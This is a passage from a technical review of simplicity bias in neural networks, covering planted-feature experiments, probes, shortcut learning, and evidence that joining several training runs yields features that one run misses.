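Whether a feature dominated also depended on which other features were available. In a second dataset, with one five-slab coordinate and 49 seven-slab ones, the networks relied entirely on the five-slab coordinate, although they had ignored five-slab coordinates when a linear one was available.

Shah and colleagues prove a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer of k units, trained on the hinge loss. One input coordinate equals the label. Another is 0 for one class and +1 or −1 at random for the other, which makes it a three-slab, and the rest are noise. After a few steps of gradient descent, each hidden weight on the linear coordinate has a size of about 2/√k, while the weights on the slab remain close to their random starting values. About half the units respond to the linear coordinate in any given example, and each has an output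 weight of size 1/√k, so the coordinate contributes

(k/2) · (2/√k) · (1/√k) = 1

to the output. A margin of 1 is where the hinge loss stops producing a gradient. The slab has no linear correlation with the label, because one class lies on both sides of the other, so it produces almost no gradient at the start, and by the time it could produce more there is little error left. In this case the network has not learned the slab at all, which the scrambling tests on their own could not have shown.

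### Attempts to bring in the complex feature

On the synthetic data, Shah and colleagues varied the networks' width and depth, activation function, optimiser, scale of the starting weights, weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Every network still relied only on the simplest coordinate. However, the fully connected networks they tested had only one or two hidden layers, and the dropout rates went no higher than 10%.

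They then made the simple feature less predictive than the complex ones. The linear coordinate now predicted 95% of the labels, while each of 49 seven-slab coordinates still predicted all of them. For each of six networks, they tried 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum, and kept the best. Test accuracy was still only 94% to 95%, and it fell to 50% when they scrambled the linear coordinate. Training accuracy was higher, between 98% and 99.9%, so the networks had memorised most of the training examples that the linear coordinate got wrong, rather than learning a slab coordinate. Simplicity bias therefore lowered accuracy even on test data from the same distribution as the training data.

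Ensembles helped only when the features were equally simple. With several five-slab coordinates and a small training set, separately trained networks learned different coordinates. Each network reached about 75% accuracy, and combining five improved on this by about 15%, and combining ten by about 20%. But when one coordinate was linear and predicted the label correctly 75% of the time, every network relied on it and made the same mistakes, so ensembles of three, five and ten all stayed at 75%. This marks a limit to the multi-view account of Allen-Zhu and Li, since an ensemble collects more features when chance determines which one each network learns, but not when every network learns the simplest one.

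Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered slightly to raise its error, made networks more robust but did not make them use more features. On MNIST-CIFAR, it raised accuracy on altered test images from almost zero to between 98% and 99%, but Shah and colleagues conclude that the networks still ignored the photographs. Their results table seems to contradict this, because it lists accuracies near 50% after the photographs were scrambled. That column is probably mislabeled and should refer to the digits, since ordinarily trained networks also score about 50% in the table, and earlier tests had shown that they ignore the photographs.

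A synthetic test supports their conclusion. The data had ten five-slab coordinates with narrow gaps between the classes and ten seven-slab coordinates with wider gaps. A classifier that combines the five-slab coordinates can withstand alterations of up to 0.30, but resisting larger ones also requires the seven-slab coordinates. Networks with 1,000 units per layer learned to withstand alterations of up to 0.25 using only the five-slab coordinates. At 0.30 and above, training failed and accuracy stayed at 50%.

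The starting weights did make a difference. Shah and colleagues mixed the weights of a random network with those of a network that already relied on seven-slabs, then trained the mixture on data that included a linear coordinate. When the pretrained weights made up half of the mixture or less, the final network relied only on the linear coordinate. When they made up more than half, it still relied somewhat on the slabs, but much less than before. Even a network that started entirely from the pretrained weights, and could already classify the data, began to use the linear coordinate too.

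### What probes find

Three years earlier, Song and colleagues tested feature competition with probes. Each of their images showed two handwritten digits side by side. One small network processed the left digit and another processed the right, and a classifier used the features from both networks to identify the left digit. After training, they froze the features and trained a linear classifier, the probe, to identify the right digit.

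They varied how often the left digit was legible, replacing it with noise in the other images, and how often the right digit was a copy of the left. If the right digit is always a copy, it carries all 3.3 bits of information about the label, but it adds information only where the left digit is illegible. Its signal is therefore about 1.7 bits when the left digit is legible in half the images and about 0.33 bits when it is legible in 90%. For any fixed rate of copying, making the left digit legible more often lowered the probe's accuracy on the right digit, even though the right digit's relation to the label had not changed. Across all settings, the correlation between signal and probe accuracy was 0.92.

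In a further test, the two digits were unrelated. A probe could identify the right digit 67.9% of the time from the features of a convolutional network trained to classify the left digit. With random weights, the same design gave 84.3%, so training on the left digit had made the right digit harder to identify. Three networks trained without labels, either to reproduce the images or to distinguish real images from generated ones, improved on their random starting weights and reached 90% to 91%.

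In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen generated images of objects that varied in shape, colour and texture. They trained two image networks to classify one of these properties, and probed for all three before and after training. In the untrained networks, colour was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture. Training made the target property easier to read, except where the probe was already perfect. It made the other two harder to read than in the untrained networks, though the probes' accuracy stayed above chance.

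They then made two properties redundant, so that either one predicted every label. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, the same order as before training. In some layers, the less favoured property was harder to read than in an untrained network. This resembles the earlier example of features a and b, and shows that training can reduce what a linear classifier can read about b. But because some of b often remains, last-layer retraining could still recover part of it.

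Another of their experiments distinguishes between computing a feature and keeping the information needed to compute it. The inputs were strings of 32 bits. Half of the bits encoded an easy feature that a linear layer can extract, and the other half encoded a hard one that requires an exclusive-or, a function that depends on whether bits differ. The hard feature always matched 90% of the labels, while the easy one matched between 50% and 100%. Once the easy feature reached 80%, the network relied on it more than on the hard one, even though the hard one was more predictive. A probe could read the hard feature only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better. But probes could still read individual input bits from the hard half with about 80% accuracy. The network had kept much of the raw information but had not computed the feature from it, so refitting the last layer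 would not recover the feature.

There is less evidence about what networks trained on MNIST-CIFAR contain. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) retested a version of the dataset and found that the network mainly used the digits, with some signs that it also lost the random features for the photographs that it had started with. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) probed the middle layers of networks trained in several rounds by a method that pushes later networks towards new features. Networks from the early rounds held substantially less information about the photographs than those from later rounds. This suggests that information about the photographs is partly missing as well as unused, though the early networks may still hold some of it.

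### Learned equally well but represented unequally

A network can learn two features perfectly and still give them very different amounts of space in its internal representation. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to predict several independent features at once, each through its own output, so that the features did not compete to determine a single label. In the simplest case, the easy feature was one input bit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. A small fully connected network learned to predict both with perfect test accuracy.

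They then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained. The easy feature explained far more than the hard one. The two directions of largest variance separated the examples by the easy feature and showed almost no trace of the hard one. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had fully learned it, most clearly while the network was learning the hard feature.

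Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. It narrowed when the network learned the hard feature first, but the easy feature still explained more of the variance in the network's activity. Another part comes from the many ways to compute a hard feature. A network can compute an exclusive-or through different intermediate steps, and its activity may reflect those steps more than the final result. Lampinen and colleagues allowed for this by counting all the variance related to the four relevant bits. By this measure, the gap vanished when the network had learned the hard feature first but remained large when it had learned both features together.

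Rarer features also explained less variance. A feature present in 10% of the examples explained less than an equally difficult one present in half of them, although the network output both perfectly. In transformers, features that came earlier in the output sequence usually explained more.

The pattern has exceptions, so variance is not a reliable guide to which feature was easy to learn. When image networks were trained to report colour, texture and shape together, colour had the largest share of the variance in plain convolutional networks, but shape did in ResNets, which add shortcut connections between layers, even though ResNets still learned colour fastest. Combining dropout with the optimiser Adam also produced a slight bias towards the hard feature by the end of training.

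A direction that accounts for very little of the variance in a network's hidden activity can still completely control an output, so variance is not a guide to which features matter to the network's answers. Lampinen and colleagues shifted the hidden activity along the direction for one feature, which reversed the network's answer for that feature and left its other answer unchanged. The hard feature needed a smaller shift.

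### More data and different networks

The amount of training data can change which feature a network relies on. Marty and colleagues tested their compression theory on a version of ColoredMNIST with three planted features. The core feature is again the digit's shape, and colour is a simpler but less reliable cue. The third is a small watermark in the last column of pixels, drawn from a bank of patterns that differs between data sources. A network has to memorise these patterns before it can use them, so a larger bank makes the feature more complex.

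New networks were trained on datasets of increasing size, and each feature was scrambled in turn to measure how much the networks relied on it. In one set of experiments, networks relied on colour when data were scarce and switched to shape when there were more data. In another, they relied most on shape at intermediate sizes and switched to the watermark on the largest datasets. Making colour less reliable moved the switch to shape to a smaller dataset size, and enlarging the bank of watermarks moved the switch to the watermark to a larger one. Across all settings, the correlation between the predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. These tests measure only reliance, so a network that has switched to shape may still represent colour, or may have represented shape before it began to use it.

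*Sometimes less is more* (October 2026) shows that more data does not always lead a network to learn the more complex feature, and that the result depends on the type of network. Its planted features are parities. The network receives d bits and must work out whether a hidden half of them contains an odd number of ones. The number of bits sets the difficulty, and added noise sets how often the feature agrees with the label. The experiments compare transformers with multilayer perceptrons (plain fully connected networks).

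With a single noiseless feature and 10,000 training steps, the perceptrons learned parities of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples and up to 22 bits from 80,000. The transformers also learned 16 bits from 8,000 examples, but did worse with more data. With 80,000 examples of an 18-bit parity, they reached only 50.6% accuracy on the training data, so the problem was slow learning rather than overfitting. They learned the same parity perfectly when the number of steps grew in proportion to the data. For a 22-bit parity, however, transformers with 240,000 examples still fitted their training data less well than those with 24,000, even with ten times as many steps.

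The paper's next experiment planted one strong feature among five weak ones. The strong feature predicted every label, while each weak one matched only 60% of them and was a parity of two, four or six bits. If their errors are independent, a majority vote of the five weak features is right about 68% of the time. Given 8,000 examples, the perceptrons and transformers both fitted the training data almost perfectly, but they struggled to use the strong feature once it had ten or more bits. When the weak features had only two bits each, the difficulty began at 14 bits. Without other features present, both types of network had learned 16-bit parities from the same number of examples in a tenth as many training steps. The weak features therefore seem to have made the strong one harder to learn, although they also made the input longer. With unlimited fresh examples, the perceptrons improved in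 every setting, but the transformers often got worse.

Overall, noise harmed the transformers less than it harmed the perceptrons, but complexity harmed the transformers more. The comparison is uneven because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different learning rates and regularisation. It still qualifies Marty and colleagues' result. Extra data may make a complex feature useful to a network, but the network must also be able to learn that feature in the available training steps.

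### Shortcuts that sometimes fail

One objection to MNIST-CIFAR is that natural data rarely contain a simple feature that predicts every label. When a shortcut fails on some training examples, those examples keep producing a gradient that could lead the network to the core feature. Several of the experiments with planted features support this. Hermann and Lampinen drew objects in which one property predicted every label and a second property was imperfectly correlated with the first. Training always enhanced the first property. In a two-feature parity experiment in *Sometimes less is more*, both types of network used the better feature at every setting once they had 80,000 examples, provided the transformers also got more training steps.

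But a shortcut does not have to be perfect to win. The noisy linear coordinate in Shah and colleagues' experiment failed on 5% of examples and still shut out features that never failed. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a simple condition for when this kind of bias appears in a linear model. The core feature has size β_c and always matches the label, while the spurious feature has size β_s and matches it with probability α. The bias appears when

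β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

When all weights are zero, the two sides of the condition are proportional to the average gradients on the two weights, so the condition identifies which weight grows faster at the start. To meet the condition, a spurious feature that is right 90% of the time needs to be only 1.25 times as large as the core feature, while one that is right 75% of the time needs to be twice as large. In simulations, the model's behaviour changed where the condition predicted.

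In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) studied cases where neither feature predicts the label perfectly. They distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how often it agrees with the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. They varied availability mainly by making one feature larger in the input. Because the two features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would use the shortcut somewhat, so they measured how much more than that a network relied on it. When the two features were equally predictive, networks favoured the more available one. If it was available enough, they favoured it even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks showed more of this bias, and linear ones showed little.

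They also analysed very wide two-layer networks in the lazy regime. With a linear activation function, the network has no bias towards the more available feature. With ReLU, a common activation function, it is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ, where a is availability and μ is a number that rises with predictivity. For features that are right 90% and 85% of the time, μ is 1.28 and 1.04, so the less predictive feature needs to be only about 1.24 times as available for the network to be more sensitive to it. However, the difference in sensitivity first appears in a ninth derivative, so the result gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size.

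The finding about linear models seems to conflict with that of Puli and colleagues, whose linear classifier relied heavily on a large spurious feature. The results probably differ because Puli and colleagues' inputs contained hundreds of noise coordinates, which the classifier could use to memorise the examples where the shortcut failed, while Hermann and colleagues' inputs contained only the two features. Natural images are closer to Puli and colleagues' data in this respect, since they contain plenty of detail for memorising exceptions.

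Hermann and colleagues then trained ResNet-18 to classify birds in photographs from the Waterbirds dataset, in which the background, land or water, is a spurious feature. The bird agreed with the label 99% of the time, and they varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds against the wrong background fell far more than it would have for an ideal classifier. Making the background smaller, removing patches of it or taking away its colour improved accuracy on these birds. The network showed a similar bias on celebrity photographs when it had to predict whether annotators had labelled a face attractive, with smiling as the other feature.

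These results answer part of the objection, because the shortcuts were imperfect and the images realistic. But the researchers still set the correlations, and they measured only the networks' outputs. A network that misclassifies a waterbird on land may have poor features for birds, or it may have good ones that its last layer weights less than the background. Features may also take up unequal amounts of room beyond small planted tasks. *Representation biases* (2025), a follow-up by Lampinen and colleagues, cites similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data.

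## Comparing one training run with several

When researchers plant features in the data, they know which one a network has ignored. With ordinary photographs, they can check whether a network has missed useful features without identifying them. They train the same network several times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and give the features from all the runs to one linear classifier. If the combined features do much better on a new task than those of any single run, each run probably lacks something useful that other runs learned.

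### What the theory predicts

Zhang and Bottou use their theorem on equivalent information to work out what should happen when the data do not change. As before, C\*(Φ) is the lowest loss that a linear classifier can reach with the representation Φ on the training distribution P. Suppose two training runs produce Φ₁ and Φ₂, and both reach the lowest C\* that any representation can reach. The proof then takes two steps:

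1. Adding features never raises C\*, so C\*(Φ₁ ∪ Φ₂) ≤ C\*(Φ₁).
2. No representation has a lower C\* than Φ₁, and this includes the joined one, so C\*(Φ₁) ≤ C\*(Φ₁ ∪ Φ₂).

The two losses are therefore equal, and the same argument works for Φ₂, so joining the representations does not lower the loss. If the loss is convex, as squared error and cross-entropy are, averaging the outputs of the best classifiers on Φ₁ and Φ₂ does not lower it either, because any weighted average of two best sets of weights is also a best set.

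The second step fails when the data change. No representation beats Φ₁ on P, but the joined representation may well beat it on a new distribution Q, as in the earlier example, where feature b was added to feature a.

Real training never quite reaches the lowest possible loss, even on P, so joining several runs should help a little in-distribution, though less as the networks get larger and better. It could help much more out-of-distribution.

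### Ten networks against one large one

Zhang and Bottou tested this on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained ResNet50, a standard image network, up to ten times with the same data and settings. They changed only the random seed, which determines the starting weights, the order of the examples and the random cropping and flipping of images. Changing the data or settings would also change the training problem, so the features could differ for reasons unrelated to what a single run leaves out.

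They then froze the networks and concatenated their last-layer features into one representation (CAT). They trained linear probes on this representation for three other datasets: iNaturalist18, which has photographs of thousands of plant and animal species, and the smaller CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10. For comparison, they trained single ResNet50s with every layer two or four times as wide. They also trained a network of four parallel ResNet50s as a whole, so that it had the same architecture as four joined networks but only one training run.

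| Network | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet | iNaturalist18 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet50 | 23.5 | 75.58% | 37.91% | 73.23% | 90.57% |
| One, twice as wide | 93.9 | 77.58% | 37.34% | 72.65% | 90.86% |
| One, four times as wide | 375 | 78.46% | 38.71% | 74.81% | 92.13% |
| Four branches trained as one network | 94 | 75.62% | 41.89% | 74.06% | 90.61% |
| Two separate runs, joined | 47 | 77.57% | 43.26% | 76.10% | 91.86% |
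| Four separate runs, joined | 94 | 78.15% | 46.55% | 78.19% | 93.09% |
| Ten separate runs, joined | 235 | 78.36% | 49.65% | 79.61% | 93.75% |

The ten joined networks and the widest single network are almost equally accurate on ImageNet. On iNaturalist18, the joined networks lead by 11 points, even though they have far fewer parameters. Making a single network four times as wide added 2.9 points on ImageNet but only 0.8 on iNaturalist18. Joining also helped with ResNet152, a much deeper network. A single ResNet152 scored 39.70% on iNaturalist18, two joined scored 45.42%, and ten joined scored 52.73%.

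Yunis repeated the comparison with a smaller network, ResNet18, and ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. A probe for CIFAR-100 reached 25.1% on a single network four times as wide as normal and 29.8% on several normal networks joined together. The joined networks reached 35.7% when Yunis penalised each new network for resembling the earlier ones in its middle layers, so runs that differ only in their seed miss some of what can be learned from the data. Separate runs also did better out-of-distribution than a single larger one in a small language-model experiment.

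### Other networks and other kinds of training

Zhang and Bottou found the same advantage with vision transformers trained on ImageNet21K, a larger version of ImageNet. Two of them joined together were more accurate on standard ImageNet than single transformers. A transformer with twice as many parameters as the joined pair was about one percentage point less accurate than the pair after further training on ImageNet.

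Joining networks helped less with self-supervised training, which uses no labels. The networks were trained with SwAV, a method that makes a network's outputs similar for altered versions of the same photograph while preventing all outputs from becoming alike. Five joined ResNet50s, with 118 million parameters in total, scored 49.12% on iNaturalist18. A single network twice as wide as normal, with 94 million parameters, scored 47.55%. The gap is under 2 points, compared with 9 points between four joined networks and the twice-as-wide network when both learned from labels. The gap is smaller mostly because doubling the single network's width added 5 points on iNaturalist18 with SwAV and nothing with labels. A larger network seems to make better use of its extra capacity when labels don't limit what it needs to learn.

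The advantage was also uneven at a larger scale. The SEER networks learned from a billion Instagram photographs using the same method. A combination of three of them, with 1.06 billion parameters in total, scored 47.18% on iNaturalist18 and 77.26% on CIFAR-100, while a single network with 1.27 billion parameters scored 46.91% and 74.93%. The three combined networks also differed in size, so this comparison tests more than the effect of the seed.

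Joining runs also helped when the new task had very few examples. In few-shot learning, a network trains on one set of classes and is then tested on many small tasks, each with five new classes and only one or five labelled examples per class. Zhang and Bottou used CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, with half the species for training and half for testing. With one example per class, a single ResNet18 averaged 69.2% accuracy and five joined ones averaged 76.2%. On miniImageNet, a small subset of ImageNet, the averages were 57.5% and 63.6%. Replacing ResNet18 with the deeper ResNet34 added at most about one percentage point.

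### Why one run does not collect the same features

In the ImageNet table, four branches trained as one network do worse than four separate networks with the same architecture. To find out why, Zhang and Bottou fitted a linear classifier to the features of each branch alone and measured its accuracy on ImageNet's training images. They found that nearly all the learning had taken place in one branch. In the four-branch network, that branch reached 74.33%, while the other three reached 9.25%, 0.96% and 0.40%, where guessing would give 0.1%. In a network with two branches, the accuracies were 73.94% and 18.05%.

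Gradient starvation is a natural explanation. All branches share one error, so once the leading branch classifies an example correctly, the others learn little from that example. Allen-Zhu and Li saw a similar loss when they trained the sum of ten networks as one model. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023) confirms that jointly trained ensembles generally do worse than ensembles of independently trained networks, but proposes a different cause. In its account, joint training can lower the shared error by inflating the differences between the members' outputs without making the members really more diverse.

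But joint training does not always lose features. Zhang and Bottou also trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 with SimSiam, another method that uses no labels, and probed them on CIFAR-100. Four branches trained together as one network scored 64.4%, slightly above the 63.1% for four networks trained separately and then joined. This might be because, without labels, one branch can't remove the training signal for the others by predicting the labels correctly. But with two branches, the separate networks again did better, at 59.4% to 55.7%, so this explanation is incomplete at best.

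A single run may also find useful features and lose them later. Zhang and Bottou suggest that features appear more or less at random during training, which tends to keep those that lower the error beyond what the others already achieve. Nothing preserves a redundant feature, and weight decay tends to remove it. This is consistent with their earlier finding that features transferred better without weight decay.

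To test this idea, they saved a ResNet18 at five evenly spaced points during one long run and joined the five snapshots. In few-shot tests with one example per class, the best snapshot scored 65.6% on CUB and the five joined scored 73.7%. On miniImageNet, the scores were 55.7% and 62.9%. The joined snapshots nearly matched five separate runs, which had reached 76.2% on CUB and 63.6% on miniImageNet. Although all five snapshots came from the same run on the same data, no single one contained everything that the five contained together.

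The comparison with separate runs is less controlled. The snapshots came from plain gradient descent at a very high learning rate, with 1,000 passes through the CUB data, while the separate runs used the Adam optimiser for 200 passes each. The result also depended on the classifier. The scores above come from a classifier that compares the directions of feature vectors, but with an ordinary linear classifier on CUB, the joined snapshots beat the joined separate runs by 72.6% to 67.0%. A very high learning rate keeps the weights moving and may make a network lose features it would otherwise keep. The experiment therefore shows that a run can drop useful features, but not how often ordinary runs do.

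### Fine-tuning a joined representation

Developers often adapt a network to a new task by fine-tuning it, which means continuing to train all its layers on that task. Zhang and Bottou found that this removed most of the benefit of joining. After fine-tuning on iNaturalist18, one ResNet50 scored 64.19%, while ten joined networks fine-tuned as a whole scored 64.39%. They argue that fine-tuning is another training run and impoverishes a rich representation in the same way as the first.

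The proposed remedy is two-stage fine-tuning, which fine-tunes each network separately, then freezes the features, joins them and fits a last layer. With ten networks, this gave 69.07% on iNaturalist18 and 88.50% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, ordinary fine-tuning gave 86.65% for the same ten networks and 85.58% for one network.

The fine-tuning result is weaker evidence of missing features than the linear probes. After fine-tuning, the network that is four times as wide scored 66.99% on iNaturalist18, so the ten networks' lead shrank from 11 points to 2. That makes sense if a single network can learn many of its missing features from the new data. The remaining lead may come largely from averaging. In two-stage fine-tuning, the new last layer starts as the average of the ten networks' last layers, then trains for only one pass at a very low learning rate. The result must be close to an ordinary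 ensemble, and Zhang and Bottou report that an ensemble of the fine-tuned networks performs almost as well.

With self-supervised networks, two-stage fine-tuning only matched single networks of similar size. It may still be a worthwhile way to get the same accuracy with fewer resources. Four joined SEER networks with 2.3 billion parameters reached 85.5% on ImageNet, close to the 85.8% of a single network with 10 billion.

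### When the new task was part of the training data

iNaturalist18 asks for distinctions between species that ImageNet may never have required, so it may seem unsurprising that one run fails to learn the features for them. Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025), in *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, consider a case that should be much easier. The pretraining data are a mixture of several distributions, and the new task is one of them. They compare two ways of getting a classifier for that task:

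- Train a network on the whole mixture, freeze its features and refit the last layer on the task.
- Train the whole network on the task alone.

They assume unlimited data for the task, so if the first method does worse, its features must be the cause. They also exclude networks that make no errors on the mixture, since these already get every task in it right. If transfer falls short even in this setting, where the task was part of the mixture, there is no reason to expect better on tasks outside it.

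The argument extends from linear probes to fine-tuning as long as the weights move only slightly. The output then changes almost linearly with the weights, as in the lazy regime, so fine-tuning amounts to fitting a linear classifier on a larger but still fixed set of features.

Yang and colleagues argue that the mixture nearly always contains a signal for the features the task needs. A feature that correlates with the label in one part of the mixture also correlates with it in the whole mixture, unless the other parts cancel the correlation exactly. But such a feature can still add little to the features the network already has. They call the resulting loss an information saturation bottleneck, in which a network that has encoded some features fails to learn others that compete with them.

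A small example illustrates such a loss. Suppose a data mixture has two equal parts. Feature c agrees with the label 90% of the time in both parts. Feature a always agrees with it in the first part, but only half the time in the second. On the mixture, c alone gives 90% accuracy and a alone gives 75%, so c is the dominant feature. If the network learns only c, refitting its last layer on the first part gives 90%, while training directly on that part would find a and reach 100%. In this example, the errors left after learning c still provide a training signal for a, so if the network doesn't learn a, something else must be preventing it. Yang and colleagues suggest that training is biased towards using few features.

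Much of their evidence comes from reinterpreting published experiments. On images that pair a handwritten digit with an item of clothing, accuracy was 97% with direct training and 94% with transferred features. With CIFAR photographs in place of the clothing, the accuracies were 90% and 81%. These gaps fit the idea of a bottleneck, but the transferred features still retained most of what the task needed.

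One objection to joining networks is that ten runs take ten times as much compute as one. To address this in a new experiment, Yang and colleagues trained ResNet50s on ImageNet and kept the total number of training steps roughly equal for both approaches, with slightly more for the single network. They then trained linear probes as before.

| Networks joined | Steps for each | ImageNet | iNaturalist18 | CIFAR-100 |
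|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450,000 | 78.4% | 33.7% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 200,000 | 78.5% | 40.4% | 74.2% |
| 4 | 100,000 | 78.3% | 42.9% | 76.8% |
| 5 | 80,000 | 77.8% | 46.2% | 77.1% |

Five short runs beat one long run by 12.5 points on iNaturalist18, so extra training cannot explain the advantage. The table doesn't separate the effect of having several runs from the effect of making them short, because it has no single network stopped after 80,000 steps. Such a network might transfer better than one trained for 450,000 steps if networks drop features as training goes on. Earlier results hint at this. Zhang and Bottou's ResNet50 was less accurate than this long run on ImageNet (75.6% against 78.4%) but more accurate on iNaturalist18 (37.9% against 33.7%), though the two used different optimisers and settings.

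### Networks trained by different methods

Changing the seed is about the smallest change one can make to a training run. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) studied larger changes in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*. They compared 82 image models with a standard ResNet-50. Some differed from it only in the seed, and others in their training settings, architecture, training objective or data. Most comparisons used only models with ImageNet accuracy between 74% and 78%, so that no model was much better than the rest.

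They compared pairs of models and counted how often exactly one of the two classified a test image correctly. This happened least often when the models differed only in the seed, and more often with each larger change, up to training on different data. CLIP, which learned from images and their captions, did better on human-made objects, while the ResNet-50 did better on nature. Averaging the outputs of the ResNet-50 (76.5% accuracy) and ALIGN (75.5%), another model trained on captioned images, gave 83.4% accuracy.

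Even much weaker models could improve an ensemble. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues started with a model that scored 82.9% and added only models that scored below 78%. The best such ensemble reached 86.7%. The weaker models could not have helped this much if accurate models learned everything that weaker ones learn.

They also ranked the features of a pair of models by a measure of diversity and counted how many a linear classifier needed to reach 76% on ImageNet. The classifier needed 512 features for models trained on different data, 1,392 for models with different architectures, and 2,304 for models that differed only in the seed. A single ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so a second seed added little that was useful for ImageNet itself, as the equivalent-information theorem would predict.

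However, CLIP was trained on different data, so it may have features that the ResNet-50 lacks only because ImageNet does not contain the information needed to learn them. Joining the two networks would then be useful in practice, but it wouldn't show that training on ImageNet misses features that could be learned from ImageNet. Runs that differ only in the seed are more informative about that, even though they differ less from each other.

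Transfer to a new task gave similar results. On Pascal VOC, a dataset of everyday scenes that can each contain several kinds of object, the model with the highest ImageNet accuracy was not the best, and the best pairs did not include it. The best pair scored 91.4%, slightly above the best single model's 90.7%.

### Does better transfer just reflect better accuracy?

Networks that do better on ordinary test data usually do better on shifted data too, so an ensemble could look more robust just because it is more accurate. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested this with 137 networks trained on CIFAR-10, 78 trained on ImageNet, and ensembles of four networks that differed only in their random seed. They compared each model's error on the usual test set with its error on a shifted one. The shifted sets included CINIC-10, which has the same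 classes as CIFAR-10 but takes its images from ImageNet, and ImageNetV2, a new collection of photographs for the ImageNet classes.

On these plots, both single networks and ensembles fell close to a straight line. When Abe and colleagues fitted a separate line to each group, the coefficients differed by at most 1%. An ensemble's accuracy on shifted data was therefore what one would expect from a single network with the same accuracy on unshifted data. This also held for ensembles that mixed different architectures.

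They also compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with one wider network that performed equally well. Both improved on a single ResNet-18, largely on the same images. The correlation between their per-image improvements was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on a shifted version of it. If the separate runs had found features that the wide network lacked, one might expect the ensemble to improve on different images than the wide network did.

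This objection doesn't apply to the ImageNet experiment, which compared models with nearly equal ImageNet accuracy. The widest network scored 78.46% and the ten joined networks 78.36%, but their accuracy on iNaturalist18 differed by 11 points. Yang and colleagues' five short runs were slightly less accurate on ImageNet than the one long run but transferred far better.

Both results can be right because the tests differ. In the tests by Abe and colleagues, the classes stay the same and each network keeps the last layer it learned in training. That layer gives little weight to features that the original task does not need, so they hardly affect the result. A linear probe for new classes can give those features as much weight as the new task requires. On this reading, several runs are mainly useful when developers refit the last layer for a new task. At least one result may be an exception.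 Zhang and Bottou found that joined networks helped on tumour images from a hospital that was not in the training data, without any refitting on that hospital's images.

### Does the probe just have more features to work with?

Joining ten ResNet50s gives the probe ten times as many features as one ResNet50 does, and a linear classifier can often perform better with more features even if they are random. Two of the comparisons in the ImageNet table hold the number of features fixed. On iNaturalist18, a network four times as wide scored 38.71%, four branches trained as one network scored 41.89%, and four separate networks joined together scored 46.55%.

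The middle figure gives the objection some support. Three of the four branches were nearly useless for ImageNet, yet the network scored 4 points more on iNaturalist18 than a single ResNet50. Four separate networks gained 8.6 points. So nearly half of their gain might come from having more features of almost any kind, and the rest needs another explanation.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues controlled for the number of features in a different way. They combined a random subset of one model's features with a complementary subset of another's, keeping the total no larger than a single ResNet-50's feature set. A classifier on the mixed features did better on ImageNet than one on the full features of either model. The gain was largest for models trained on different data, so this result supports varying the training method more than varying the seed.

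Distillation is a stricter test of what different seeds contribute. Zhang and Bottou trained one ResNet18 to reproduce the outputs of five others, using a separate output layer for each, so that its single representation had to serve all five. With one example per class, this network scored 76.2% on CUB, the same as the five joined networks and 7 points more than an ordinary ResNet18. On miniImageNet, it scored 62.9%, just below the 63.6% of the five joined networks. A larger representation cannot explain these gains, because the distilled network's representation is no larger than an ordinary ResNet18's. The result also shows that a ResNet18 has room for the additional features, so the network's size does not explain why ordinary training fails to find them.

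Distillation does not always recover the full benefit of joining several networks. In the SimSiam experiment, a single network scored 55.3% on CIFAR-100, ten joined networks scored 66.2%, and one network distilled from the ten scored 61.4%. After fine-tuning on iNaturalist18, a ResNet50 distilled from five others was no better than an ordinary one. A distilled network learns from graded scores instead of plain labels, which might improve its features regardless of how many networks it imitates. Distilling from a single network would have separated this effect from that of imitating several.

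### Does joining runs just average out noise?

Averaging several networks can help even if they all have the same features. Abe and colleagues show this for the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the predicted probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. For any example,

average score of the members − score of the ensemble = variance of the members' predictions.

Suppose there are two classes, and two networks give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.26. The averaged prediction is 0.7, which scores 0.18. The difference of 0.08 equals the variance of the predictions, summed over the two classes. This gain would appear even if both networks had the same features but weighted them differently.

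A probe on joined features could benefit in a similar way. If each run learned a slightly noisy version of the same feature, the probe could average them into a cleaner one. But cleaner features should also help on ImageNet, where ten joined networks gained only 2.8 points over one, compared with 11.7 on iNaturalist18. The widest single network gained the same amount on ImageNet but almost nothing on iNaturalist18. Averaging out noise therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gain, though it could, because telling similar species apart may require more precise features than ImageNet does.

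These comparisons measure the total value of the runs' combined features, so they can't distinguish features that a run never learned from features that it learned only partly or imprecisely. None of them identifies a particular feature that one run has and another lacks, which would be a more direct test.

Comparing one run with several can also underestimate what the single run misses. If every run learns the same dominant feature and ignores the same others, combining them adds nothing, just as Shah and colleagues' ensembles gained nothing when every member relied on the same planted feature.

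## Testing what a trained network already contains

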